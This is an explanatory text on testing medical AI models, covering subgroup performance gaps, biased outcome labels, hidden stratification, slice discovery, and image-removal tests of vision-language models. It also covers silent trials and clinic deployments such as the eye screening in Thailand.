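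Models that are about equally good overall can differ in accuracy for a subgroup, such as patients with heart disease. A developer who picks one for its overall score is therefore also choosing, perhaps unknowingly, how accurate the predictions will be for those patients. Researchers call disagreement between equally good models predictive multiplicity. Similarly, retrained covid models performed equally well on internal images but differently on external ones.

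Adu Bonsu trained two kinds of model to predict deaths in intensive care and tested them on 50,650 admissions from two American databases. In nine of the 158 subgroups, the models' AUROCs differed by clearly more than a minimum set in advance. Eight of these subgroups involved a heart diagnosis, but only the group of all 3,386 heart patients was large enough for a firm result. No group met his full rule for high priority, which also depended on how many patients died.

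The two models differed in overall performance, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75. That gap is more than twice the largest that Adu Bonsu counted as a tie, so the findings show where a better model and a worse one differ. The ranking of the subgroups had almost no correlation (0.03) with the sizes of the gaps in a separate set of patients, so a hospital should not treat a ranked list of "worst groups" from one dataset as settled.

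Similarly accurate models can also disagree less often than this work might suggest. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examined many models that predict whether a person will reoffend, with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. For nearly 70% of people, every model gave the same prediction. The models mostly made the same errors, and their predictions differed for people close to the threshold. If every available model is wrong about the same patients, switching models will not help those patients.

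### When the recorded outcome is the problem

These tests all compare predictions with a recorded outcome, so they can miss a serious failure if that outcome means different things in different groups. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found such a failure in commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted what patients' care would cost.

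The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients, and the software treated lower spending as better health.

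To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testing the scores against costs would have found little wrong, because the two groups had similar costs at a given score. The researchers found the gap only because they could also compare the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results.

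### Missed illness on chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models to read chest X-rays. They used three public American datasets, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in total. They then compared how often the models labelled ill patients' images "no finding" in each patient group.

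In the dataset from a Boston hospital, the models missed illness more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. They often missed it even more in patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, they missed illness more often in Hispanic women than in white women. The researchers left out groups with 15 or fewer members.

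The same groups had fewer false alarms. Poor images or careless labels would probably have increased both false alarms and missed illnesses, so the researchers concluded that the models too often classified these patients as healthy. In the NIH dataset, the models instead missed more illness in men and in patients over 80. Few of its patients were that old, and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses it is studying.

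Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later tested whether developers could remove such gaps, in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston images, covering four diagnostic tasks and several methods for making error rates more equal. Models trained without these methods had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. The methods could nearly close the gaps in Boston with little loss of AUROC.

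The correction often did not hold when the team tested the models on images from five other sources, including hospitals in Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston usually had a higher AUROC elsewhere too, but models that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of task and patient attribute. In five of them, the models with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was only weak.

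A model trained at Stanford missed illness about equally often in women and men there, but in Boston it missed illness more often in women, by 3.2 percentage points. Compared with Stanford, the rate of missed illness was 3.9 points higher in women and 0.8 points higher in men. A small gap at the developer's hospital is therefore weak evidence of a small gap at the buyer's, and each hospital has to measure its own.

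A network trained to find disease also stores information that a second model can use to predict a patient's age, sex or race. If developers have no outside data, Yang and colleagues suggest choosing the network with the least of this information. On average, this led to smaller gaps between subgroups on outside data than choosing the network with the smallest gap on the developers' own data.

Newer kinds of model still perform unequally across subgroups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined models trained on images and text together, and found that their rates of missed illness differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

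With language models, the result can also depend on the wording of the test. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, asked one small model to write about Christian and Muslim men and women in various jobs, and counted stereotyped words. The rate was above 5% for all four groups when they asked the model to continue a story, but below 5% for all four when they asked for a memo from a personnel department. They want developers to report the kinds of prompt they used, the groups and intersections, the minimum number of cases in each, and how often the model refused to answer.

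### A gap in the best possible model

Error rates can differ between subgroups even when a model's predictions are as good as the available information allows. Suppose the only information is a blood test. Patients with a low result have a 10% risk of infection and those with a high result have a 40% risk, whatever their age. The model predicts these risks and raises an alert at 20%, so it flags everyone with a high result. High results are more common among older patients, so a larger share of uninfected patients are flagged in that group than among younger patients.

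| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Low result (10% risk) | 800 | 200 |
| High result (40% risk) | 200 | 800 |
| Infected | 160 | 340 |
| Infected and flagged | 80 | 320 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 94% |
| Specificity | 86% | 27% |
| PPV | 40% | 40% |

The model misses half of infections in younger patients but only 6% in older ones. Yet its predicted risks are correct in both groups, and patients with the same blood result get the same prediction. Its AUROC is also lower in older patients (0.61, versus 0.68 in younger ones), so some of the sepsis alert's weakness in patients over 69 might remain even in a perfect model.

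The hospital could make the two sensitivities equal by raising one or lowering the other. To find 94% of infections in younger patients, it would have to flag about 706 of the 800 with low results, which would find 71 more infections but produce roughly 635 more false alerts. It could instead lower sensitivity in older patients to 50% by ignoring the high results of 375 of them, 150 of whom have the infection. Researchers call the second approach levelling down because it makes one group worse off without helping anyone.

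As in this example, the X-ray models that missed more illness in some groups also raised fewer false alarms in those groups. A single threshold produces this pattern in a group where illness is rarer, and illness was much rarer among patients under 20. Differences in risk may therefore explain part of the gap by age, though this does not rule out other causes.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict is a mathematical one. If p is the share of a group that is ill, the definitions of the measures lead to this equation:

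False alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

The false alarm rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags, or 1 minus specificity. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but a different prevalence (p), their false alarm rates must differ, unless the model raises no false alarms or never flags an ill patient. Alexandra Chouldechova drew attention to this relationship in a 2017 paper on predicting reoffending.

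Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016. Let x be the average score of a group's ill patients and y the average score of its healthy ones. If the scores are calibrated, the average over the whole group equals the share who are ill:

px + (1 − p)y = p

If a model is calibrated in a group, its average score there equals p, the share of patients who are ill. This means that px + (1 − p)y = p, where x is the average score of ill patients and y is the average score of healthy ones. If the model also has equal error rates at every threshold in two groups, x and y are the same in both. When p differs between the groups, the equation can then hold for both only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means that every ill patient gets a score of 1 and every healthy patient gets 0. So when groups differ in how common the illness is, no imperfect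 model can be calibrated in each of them and also have equal error rates at every threshold.

Yang and colleagues saw this conflict in practice. Among their models for detecting healthy X-rays, those with more equal error rates across age groups tended to have less equal calibration (a correlation of −0.85).

### Finding the cause of a gap

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out which performance gaps the best possible model would show, depending on how the groups differ. The table gives three of their cases. "Told the group" means the model receives age, sex or race as an input.

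| How the groups differ | Calibrated in each group? | Equal error rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Only in their mix of inputs | Yes | Not in general |
| Only in how common the illness is | If told the group | If not told the group |
| In the risk for patients with the same inputs | If told the group | Not in general |

The blood test is an example of the first row. The two hospitals with infection rates of 5% and 1% are an example of the second row, because the model had the same sensitivity and specificity at both but predicted risks that were too high at the hospital with the 1% rate.

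Pfohl and colleagues test which case applies by adapting a method that Cai and colleagues used to compare two hospitals. They weight the patients in the whole population so that its mix of inputs matches one group's, then compare the model's performance in the weighted population with its performance in that group. In the blood test example, a tester would weight all 2,000 patients so that 80% had low results, the same share as among younger patients. The sensitivity in the weighted population would be 50%, the same as in the younger group, so the mix of blood results explains the whole gap.

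In tests on American census data, the inputs to a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 explained much of the difference between racial and ethnic groups. The inputs to a model that predicted enrolment in public health insurance generally did not, and adding each person's race or ethnicity improved that model's predictions for nearly every group.

The method can make a bad model look acceptable. Suppose a model is badly wrong about people with high blood results because its training data included very few of them. It will be equally wrong about younger and older patients with high results, so the gap in performance between the age groups will appear to come from their different mix of inputs, even though more training data would reduce it. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using the method in addition to ordinary subgroup results. They also warn that some biases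 in how people were selected or how their outcomes were recorded cannot be detected from the data alone.

### Is a gap a defect?

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues regard a higher rate of missed illness in one group as a harm in itself. When a model wrongly classifies a patient as healthy, she waits longer for treatment, and the delay is no less harmful if the illness is rarer in her group. They want equal rates of missed illness across age, sex and race, even where disease is more common in some groups, and they want regulators to check for this before approval. They add that doctors already underdiagnose many of the same groups. A model trained on doctors' records can reproduce this underdiagnosis and make it worse.

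Pfohl and colleagues consider equal performance an unreliable sign of fairness when groups differ in health. Even the most accurate model for each group will usually have error rates that differ between groups, and forcing them to be equal may worsen predictions for some patients. Developers should instead investigate the cause of a gap. The training data may contain too few people from the group, an important input may be missing, or the recorded outcome may be biased, and each of these problems needs a different remedy. The argument assumes that accurate predictions for every group promote fairness, which Pfohl and colleagues say should not be taken for granted.

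The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also have doubts about setting a separate threshold for each group, because it can require making the model worse for some patients. Pfohl and colleagues' argument does not justify accepting a sensitivity of 50% for younger patients. By their reasoning, these patients need a better test, because raising sensitivity by changing the threshold would produce too many false positives.

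Poor calibration in a subgroup is easier to judge than a gap in error rates. Predicted risks that are too low for one group lead doctors to undertreat it, and differences in risk between groups do not justify this. A report should therefore give calibration and both error rates for each group, along with the share of the group that is ill, so that readers can see how much of any gap in error rates might be due to differences in how common the illness is. The outcome must also measure what the hospital cares about, as Obermeyer and colleagues' results show.

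### Race as a category

Researchers also disagree about whether race is a suitable category for these tests. Those in favor argue that people's race affects how others treat them, including whether they get medical care. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias in the cost predictions only because the hospital had recorded how patients described their own race. Grouping the same patients by a physical trait would not have measured the disadvantage directly.

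Buolamwini and Gebru argue that race is a poor category for testing software that analyses faces. Racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and people in the same category can have very different skin types. Testing the software on Black people with fairly light skin would do little to predict how well it works for those with darker skin. Skin type is also more closely related to a likely cause of the errors, since default camera settings often suit lighter skin.

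Barocas and colleagues describe another difficulty with social categories, which is that someone has to assign people to them. Asking people is best, but testers often have only photographs or official records. Guessing race or gender from appearance can be wrong, and can be offensive even when it is right. Some people may not want a dataset that records their group to exist. Testers could group people by skin type or hair length instead, but that can't settle whether a system works worse for Black people or for women.

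The choice of subgroup categories should depend on the suspected cause of a difference in performance. Skin type suits a model that uses camera images, and self-reported race suits one that depends on past access to care. Where both might matter, a report can include both. It should always state who assigned the categories and how.

### What the dataset has to record

Testers can compare only the groups that a dataset identifies. Four of the six X-ray datasets that Yang and colleagues used had no information on race. The Boston hospital recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 of its images lacked this information.

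STANDING Together, an international project on the diversity of health data, published 29 recommendations in 2024 after consulting more than 350 people from 58 countries. Eighteen are for people who publish datasets. They should describe who is in the data and who is missing, how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity and sex, why some values are absent, and what biases they know of.

The other 11 are for people who use the data to build or test a model. They should identify in advance the groups at risk of harm in the setting where the model will be used, compare its performance in those groups, and report any group they could not test with the data. The relevant groups depend on the setting. Insurance type matters in the United States, for example, but would be of little use to a hospital in a country with a single public insurer.

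Following these recommendations won't add missing patients to a dataset, but it can alert developers to the gap before they build a model. A developer who learns from the documentation that a dataset includes only three people on home dialysis can find more such patients, or tell hospitals that the model's performance in them is unknown.

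## How can testers find failures they did not think to look for?

Some groups are not labeled in a dataset because nobody thought to record them. The NIH's collection of chest X-rays, for example, does not record which patients had a chest drain, the tube that treats a collapsed lung. This omission hid a serious failure in a model trained on these images.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist found a failure by looking through a model's mistakes. Many of the collapsed lungs the model had missed were in patients without a chest drain. The radiologist then checked every collapsed lung in the test set for a drain, and the team calculated the model's results separately for cases with and without one.

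| Collapsed lungs | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The model had apparently learned to rely on the drain, the shortcut Zech and colleagues had warned about. It did worst on untreated patients, who can die, while treated patients are usually in little danger.

This is hard to see in the overall figure because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. If the model ranks both groups against the same patients without a collapsed lung, the overall AUROC is the average of the two groups' AUROCs, weighted by group size. Even random guessing on the untreated patients (an AUROC of 0.5 instead of 0.77) would have lowered the overall AUROC by only about 0.05. The published group figures average to 0.91, which does not exactly match the published overall AUROC, so the comparison groups probably differed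 a little.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for unrecorded kinds of case within one label. They found it in a hip fracture detector with an AUROC of 0.994. The detector caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which made up 6% of fractures and about a third of those it missed.

A radiologist can look for such groups by labelling the test cases in more detail beforehand, but will label only the distinctions they think of. Reviewing the model's errors, as with the drains, doesn't require thinking of the distinctions in advance, but someone has to notice a pattern, and a rare kind of case may produce only two or three errors. Both methods take a lot of a specialist's time.

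### Searching with software

Software can do part of the search. Slice discovery looks for slices, or sets of cases with something in common, in which a model does badly. Most methods start from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces, one for each image. Similar images get similar lists, so the software groups images whose lists are close together.

Domino, which Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, groups cases by their content and by the model's errors at the same time. For a case with embedding z, true label y and predicted label ŷ, it calculates how well the case fits each slice:

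P(slice) × P(z | slice) × [P(y | slice) × P(ŷ | slice)]^γ

P(slice) is the slice's share of all cases, and P(z | slice) is high if the image looks like the others in the slice. The part in brackets is high if the slice contains many cases with the same true label as the image and many with the same prediction. Domino adjusts the slices until they fit the data as well as possible. The tester chooses γ, and if it is zero, Domino ignores errors and groups images only by appearance. If γ is very large, Domino groups all the missed collapsed lungs together, however different they look. A value in between could produce a slice of similar-looking collapsed lungs that the model classified as healthy.

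In the last step, Domino describes the slice using CLIP, a pair of networks that give images and phrases comparable embeddings. It averages the embeddings of the images in the slice, subtracts the average for the whole class, and finds the phrases whose embeddings are closest to the result. The subtraction removes what all the images share, such as being chest X-rays.

Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, developed a related method that can work without knowing the right answers. It splits images into easy and hard ones by the model's confidence and clusters each set separately. Then it compares each hard cluster with the most similar easy cluster, using a long list of candidate sentences. Here is a made-up example for a model that labels street scenes:

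| Sentence | Similarity to hard cluster | Similarity to easy cluster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A street with parked cars | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| A street at night | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| A snowy mountain | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The sentence about parked cars describes the hard images well, but it describes the easy ones equally well, so it does not explain why the hard images are hard. Picking the sentence with the largest difference in similarity between the two clusters would give the snowy mountain, which describes neither cluster. One version of the method therefore first drops sentences whose similarity to the hard cluster is below a cut-off, such as 0.25, and then picks the largest difference among the rest, which is the street at night.

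Csurka and colleagues count a sentence describing a failure as correct if the model's average performance on images that fit the sentence is lower than its overall average by more than a margin the tester chooses. Testers can then score the search itself by the share of its sentences that are correct.

The method can only return sentences that are on the list. If it has to sort images by the model's confidence, it will also count an image as easy when the model is confident but wrong, and those errors may be the most dangerous.

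Slice discovery misses many failures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple clustering method on failures they already knew about. It worked for collapsed lungs, where 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. But it missed a known failure on X-rays of arms and legs. The model had an AUROC of 0.98 for images showing metal implants and 0.76 for worn joints, yet the high-error and low-error clusters contained nearly the same share of each. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino, another slice discovery method, on 1,235 problems with a known failing slice, and it correctly identified the slice in 36% of them.

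*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason for the misses. Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant differences, such as how the technician took the image. A tester who uses the model's own embeddings may therefore find little trace of the scanner in them, even when the scanner affects the errors.

### Testing behaviour

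Testers can also write test cases instead of searching through existing ones. CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2020 for language software, uses three types of test. Applied to the infection model, they might look like this:

| Type | Example | The model fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum ability | A patient with textbook signs of severe infection | It raises no alert |
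| Invariance | The same temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius | The score changes |
| Expected change | The same patient with a much higher lactate level | The score falls |

Invariance and expected-change tests do not require knowing whether the patient was ill, so a hospital can run them on any records it has. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) argue that choosing the best model is a different task from finding out how good it is. They want developers of text-generating models to publish reports that demonstrate the models' shortcomings with suites of tests.

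*PSF-Med* (2026) applies an invariance test to models that answer questions about medical images. It rewords yes-or-no questions without changing their meaning and counts how often the answer flips. Flip rates ranged from 3% to 37% across nine models. However, some of the models with the lowest rates were consistent because they ignored the image, so a low flip rate is reassuring only if another test shows that the model uses the image.

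Some flips would occur without any rewording, because these models can give different answers to the same question. The project's leaderboard, PSF-Med (2026), includes a repeat run for one model, GPT-5 mini. On X-rays from Boston, 11.2% of its answers flipped after rewording, but 7.5% changed when the testers ran the same questions again. On Spanish X-rays, the figures were 2.4% and 2.0%. Much of the apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore be randomness.

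### Taking away or changing the image

A model that reads X-rays should do much worse without the X-ray. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares answers under five conditions: the real image, a blank one, one with its pixels shuffled, no image, and a similar image from another case.

In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a large study of this kind, "Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications". The figures below come from its preprint, *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The Microsoft researchers tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. The sixth, DeepSeek-VL2,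 got only a third of the NEJM questions right even with the images.

| Test | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **743 NEJM questions** | 80.9 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 75.9 | 66.9 |
| Image removed | 67.6 | 65.0 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 37.3 |
| **1,141 JAMA questions** | 86.6 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Image removed | 82.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| **175 NEJM questions that need the image** | 66.3 | 67.4 | 61.7 | 58.9 | 46.3 |
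| Image removed | 37.7 | 37.1 | 37.7 | 33.7 | 3.4 |
| Image removed, options reordered | 32.0 | 33.1 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 0.6 |
| Image removed, wrong options replaced | 20.0 | 17.1 | 20.0 | 17.1 | 2.3 |
| Image kept, wrong options replaced | 90.9 | 92.6 | 89.1 | 85.1 | 84.0 |
| **40 NEJM questions tied to a visual feature** | 83.3 | 80.8 | 76.7 | 71.7 | 36.7 |
| Image swapped to fit a wrong option | 51.7 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 41.7 |

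A doctor could answer some of these questions from the case description alone, so a good score without the image is not necessarily a failure. Gu and colleagues therefore had clinicians pick out 175 questions that nobody should be able to answer from the text alone. Guessing among five options would give 20%, but four of the models scored between 34% and 38%. GPT-4o usually refused to answer, which a doctor would prefer, but the benchmark counts refusals as errors, so the model scored 3.4%.

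The options seem to have contained clues. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, accuracy without the image fell to about the level of guessing. Memory may have helped too, since many of the questions are available online. The evidence from reordering the options is weaker. Reordering lowered GPT-5's score without the image by 5.7 percentage points, but that is only ten questions, and its score with the image rose by eight questions. Gu and colleagues say the rise may be random variation, and the same could be true of the drop.

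In the last test, each image was replaced with one that made a previously wrong option correct. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop in scores as evidence that models match familiar images to familiar answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept giving the old answer and scored close to zero, whereas GPT-5 gave the new answer 51.7% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. With 40 questions, GPT-5's score is also very uncertain, with a range of roughly 37% to 66%.

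The team also asked models to reason step by step on about 100 questions, which lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. When the researchers read the explanations, they found correct answers justified by features that were not in the image.

### Results for newer models

The models in the preprint were already out of date when the journal version appeared, so the scores are little help in choosing which current model to buy. However, later tests found similar weaknesses in newer models.

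*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) reports tests of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on six benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and they often described images that nobody had sent. The team then trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading model, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. This result is better evidence about the benchmark than about the leading models, because it shows that a model can score highly on those questions without reading the images.

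In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) swapped the X-rays in 2,548 yes-or-no questions for ones with the opposite diagnosis. Four systems used the image but kept about half of their originally correct answers, all of which should have changed. Another system answered yes regardless of the image.

PSF-Med's August 2026 results include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, whose makers have since released newer models. The testers used the 500 hardest questions from each dataset, so the scores are not typical. Always giving the more common answer would score 59% on the Boston questions and 60% on the Spanish ones.

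| Correct answers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, real image | 71% | 64% |
| Boston, another image | 62% | 56% |
| Boston, no image | 44% | 63% |
| Spain, real image | 88% | 72% |
| Spain, another image | 71% | 58% |
| Spain, no image | 63% | 73% |

Sol clearly benefited from the images, while Opus 5 was about as accurate without them. The images may still have affected Opus 5's answers, because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese licensing exams, separates the two by sorting questions into four groups: right with and without the image, right only with it, right only without it, and wrong both times. Of the 478 Boston questions that Opus 5 answered without an image, it got 66 right only with the image and 66 right only without it. The two accuracy figures alone would hide these changes, though some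 of them may be random, since the testers did not repeat the run for this model.

The scores with another image also need careful interpretation, because the testers knew that for nearly half of the Spanish questions, the replacement image had the same correct answer as the original. Even a perfect model would therefore have kept many of its points when the image was replaced.

### Confirming a failure

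Some slices will look bad by chance, as with groups chosen in advance, but a search may cover far more slices than there would be chosen groups. Suppose a model catches 80% of infections in every kind of patient, and a tester examines 200 slices with 25 infected patients each. About three or four of the slices will show a sensitivity of 60% or less by chance. Software that uses errors to form the slices makes this worse, because it groups together cases the model happened to miss.

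*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows how much chance can contribute. The paper gave five models 4,751 questions without the images and flagged every question that at least one model answered correctly. This flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, but five models guessing at random would have produced a figure of 70%. It also flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions, which is better evidence that the text gave the answer away, because a lucky guess is much less likely there.

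To confirm a slice, the tester should first define it by a rule that someone can apply to new patients, such as "collapsed lung, no drain", rather than by a cluster number. The tester then collects new cases that fit the rule and measures performance on those alone. If sensitivity in the slice is 60% instead of 80%, about 40 new infected patients would give a good chance of detecting the difference. The tester should report the estimate from the new cases, because the original one is probably too pessimistic. An explanation, such as the model's reliance on the drain, makes a slice more believable but cannot replace the new data.

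A real failure under artificial stress may not matter in a hospital, because patients' cases don't come with five answer options. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review, warns that test data can differ from routine records in structure and completeness. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* tests models on exam questions and then on realistic health conversations to see whether the same weaknesses appear in both.

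Testers can remove the image to simulate an upload that fails without anyone noticing, but the result depends on how they do it. Asadi and colleagues found that models scored markedly lower when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when it was removed without comment, which is closer to a failed upload. A single word in the prompt can also change the result. In *Hearsay* (2026), a Claude model given no image diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time when the prompt contained "skin mole", and refused every time when it contained "skin lesion". A tester who had tried only "skin lesion" would have reported that the model was safe.

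### Reporting a search that found nothing

"We found no further failure modes" could mean that a team searched thoroughly or that it hardly looked. Readers need to know what the search covered and what it was capable of finding. The best way to measure the second is to plant failures. The team can retrain the model without one kind of case, confirm that the new version does badly on that kind, and see whether the search finds the gap. A report might then read as follows, with made-up figures:

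> The detector missed 90 of the 600 X-rays of collapsed lungs that we searched. A radiologist reviewed all 90, and software divided the 600 into 12 clusters of at least 30 images. The detector's sensitivity was below 70% in two clusters, compared with 85% overall. We described each of the two in words and collected 100 new cases of each kind. Sensitivity on the new cases was 83% for one kind and 86% for the other, so we do not report either as a failure. To check the software, we planted eight known failures, and it found three. It could not have found a failure in a kind of case with fewer than 30 images. All the images came from two hospitals, and none came from a portable scanner.

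The software found three of the eight planted failures, so it would probably miss more than half of the problems of that kind. The team might find more with different embeddings or smaller clusters, but no method can find a failure in cases that are not in the data. If one patient in 1,000 has an unusual condition that confuses the model, a random test set of 500 patients has a 61% chance of including nobody with that condition.

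## What can only be learned by testing in the place of use?

Most of the tests described so far used cases already collected. Such tests can't show whether a laboratory result reaches the model in time, whether a nurse acts on an alert, or whether patients end up healthier. A hospital can learn these things in stages, starting with tests that don't affect anyone's care.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
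|---|---|---|
| Old records from the new hospital | Effects of different patients, equipment or definitions | Inputs that arrive late or not at all in live use |
| More recent records | Effects of changes in treatment, coding or equipment since the model was built | The same, and any changes still to come |
| Silent trial | Missing inputs, slow connections, patients who get no score, the number of alerts | What staff and patients do with the output |
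| Small live evaluation | Ignored alerts, extra work, confusion, delays | Whether patients do better than they would have without the model, or rare harms |
| Randomised trial | The average effect on patients | The effect of a later version or in a different kind of hospital |
| Continuing monitoring | New problems with inputs, alerts and staff responses | Without a comparison group, whether a fall in accuracy comes from the model or from better care |

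### Old records and silent trials

The first two tests are quick because the outcomes are already known. They can detect many of the failures described earlier, such as the pneumonia model's weaker performance on X-rays from Indiana. But a finished record can contain information that nobody had when the model would have run. If a nurse takes a blood sample at nine and the result arrives at eleven, the record may list the result under nine, so a test on that record lets the model use it two hours too early.

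A silent trial avoids this problem by running the model on live data without showing its output to the people making decisions. In the trials that *STEP* (2026) describes, developers also freeze the model, so the results apply to a single version. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) lists what a hospital can measure this way: how long scores take to arrive, how often inputs are missing, how many patients get a score, and how well the model works at each stage of care.

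*The silent trial* describes a model that predicted which infants had a kidney swollen by a blockage, with an AUROC of 0.90. When researchers ran it silently on new patients, so that no infant's care depended on it, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. They found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data.

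*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a silent trial outside medicine. Researchers used a model to list 100 people at risk of becoming homeless within a year, while officials went on allocating rental assistance as before. Over that year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. Only 12 of the 100 received rental assistance, and the model's list would have brought help to 17 people whom the existing system missed.

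The trial could not show whether assistance would have kept those people in their homes, so the researchers planned a randomised trial to find out. The figure of 22 may slightly understate the model's accuracy, because the assistance may have prevented homelessness among some of the 12 who got it.

Hospitals still publish few silent trials. A review cited in *STEP* found 75 in 16 countries. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Melissa McCradden, who worked on the review, calls silent trials a low-risk way to test technology and argues for international guidelines on how to run them.

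### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody treats the damage early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to an MIT Technology Review article, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google had a model that detected this retinal damage with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes.

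Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when nurses in 11 Thai clinics used the system. Over eight months, the researchers watched the screening and interviewed the nurses. They found that busy clinics could not always produce images of the quality the model required. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images.

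Rejecting a blurred image is sensible because the model might otherwise miss the disease. The harm came from the follow-up rule, under which clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not take time off work. Some nurses also lost time trying to retake or edit rejected images that they believed showed healthy eyes.

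The software also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

The rejected images could be handled without a new model. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team changed the study's rules so that eye specialists reviewed these images with the patient's records before deciding on a referral. She also reports that nurses could identify a positive result immediately and that patients got quicker referrals.

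The model seems to have been accurate in Thai clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports 94.7% accuracy in detecting sight-threatening disease, in a study of 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. Regional specialists checked every image as a precaution. The two studies are compatible, because a model can grade some images accurately and still cause trouble by rejecting others. A commentary on the larger study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, describes the findings on feasibility and delivery of care as more valuable than the accuracy figures. It also raises unanswered questions about the supposed advantages, such as whether patients are more likely to follow a referral they receive on the spot.

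Small live evaluations are good at finding problems of this sort, which appear within days, but poor at ruling out rare harm. In Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could be nearly 4%. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, so it could not show whether patients were better off.

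### Language models and the people who use them

The problems in Thailand came from cameras, lighting and internet connections. A model can also fail because people do not enter the information it needs, or do not follow its recommendations.

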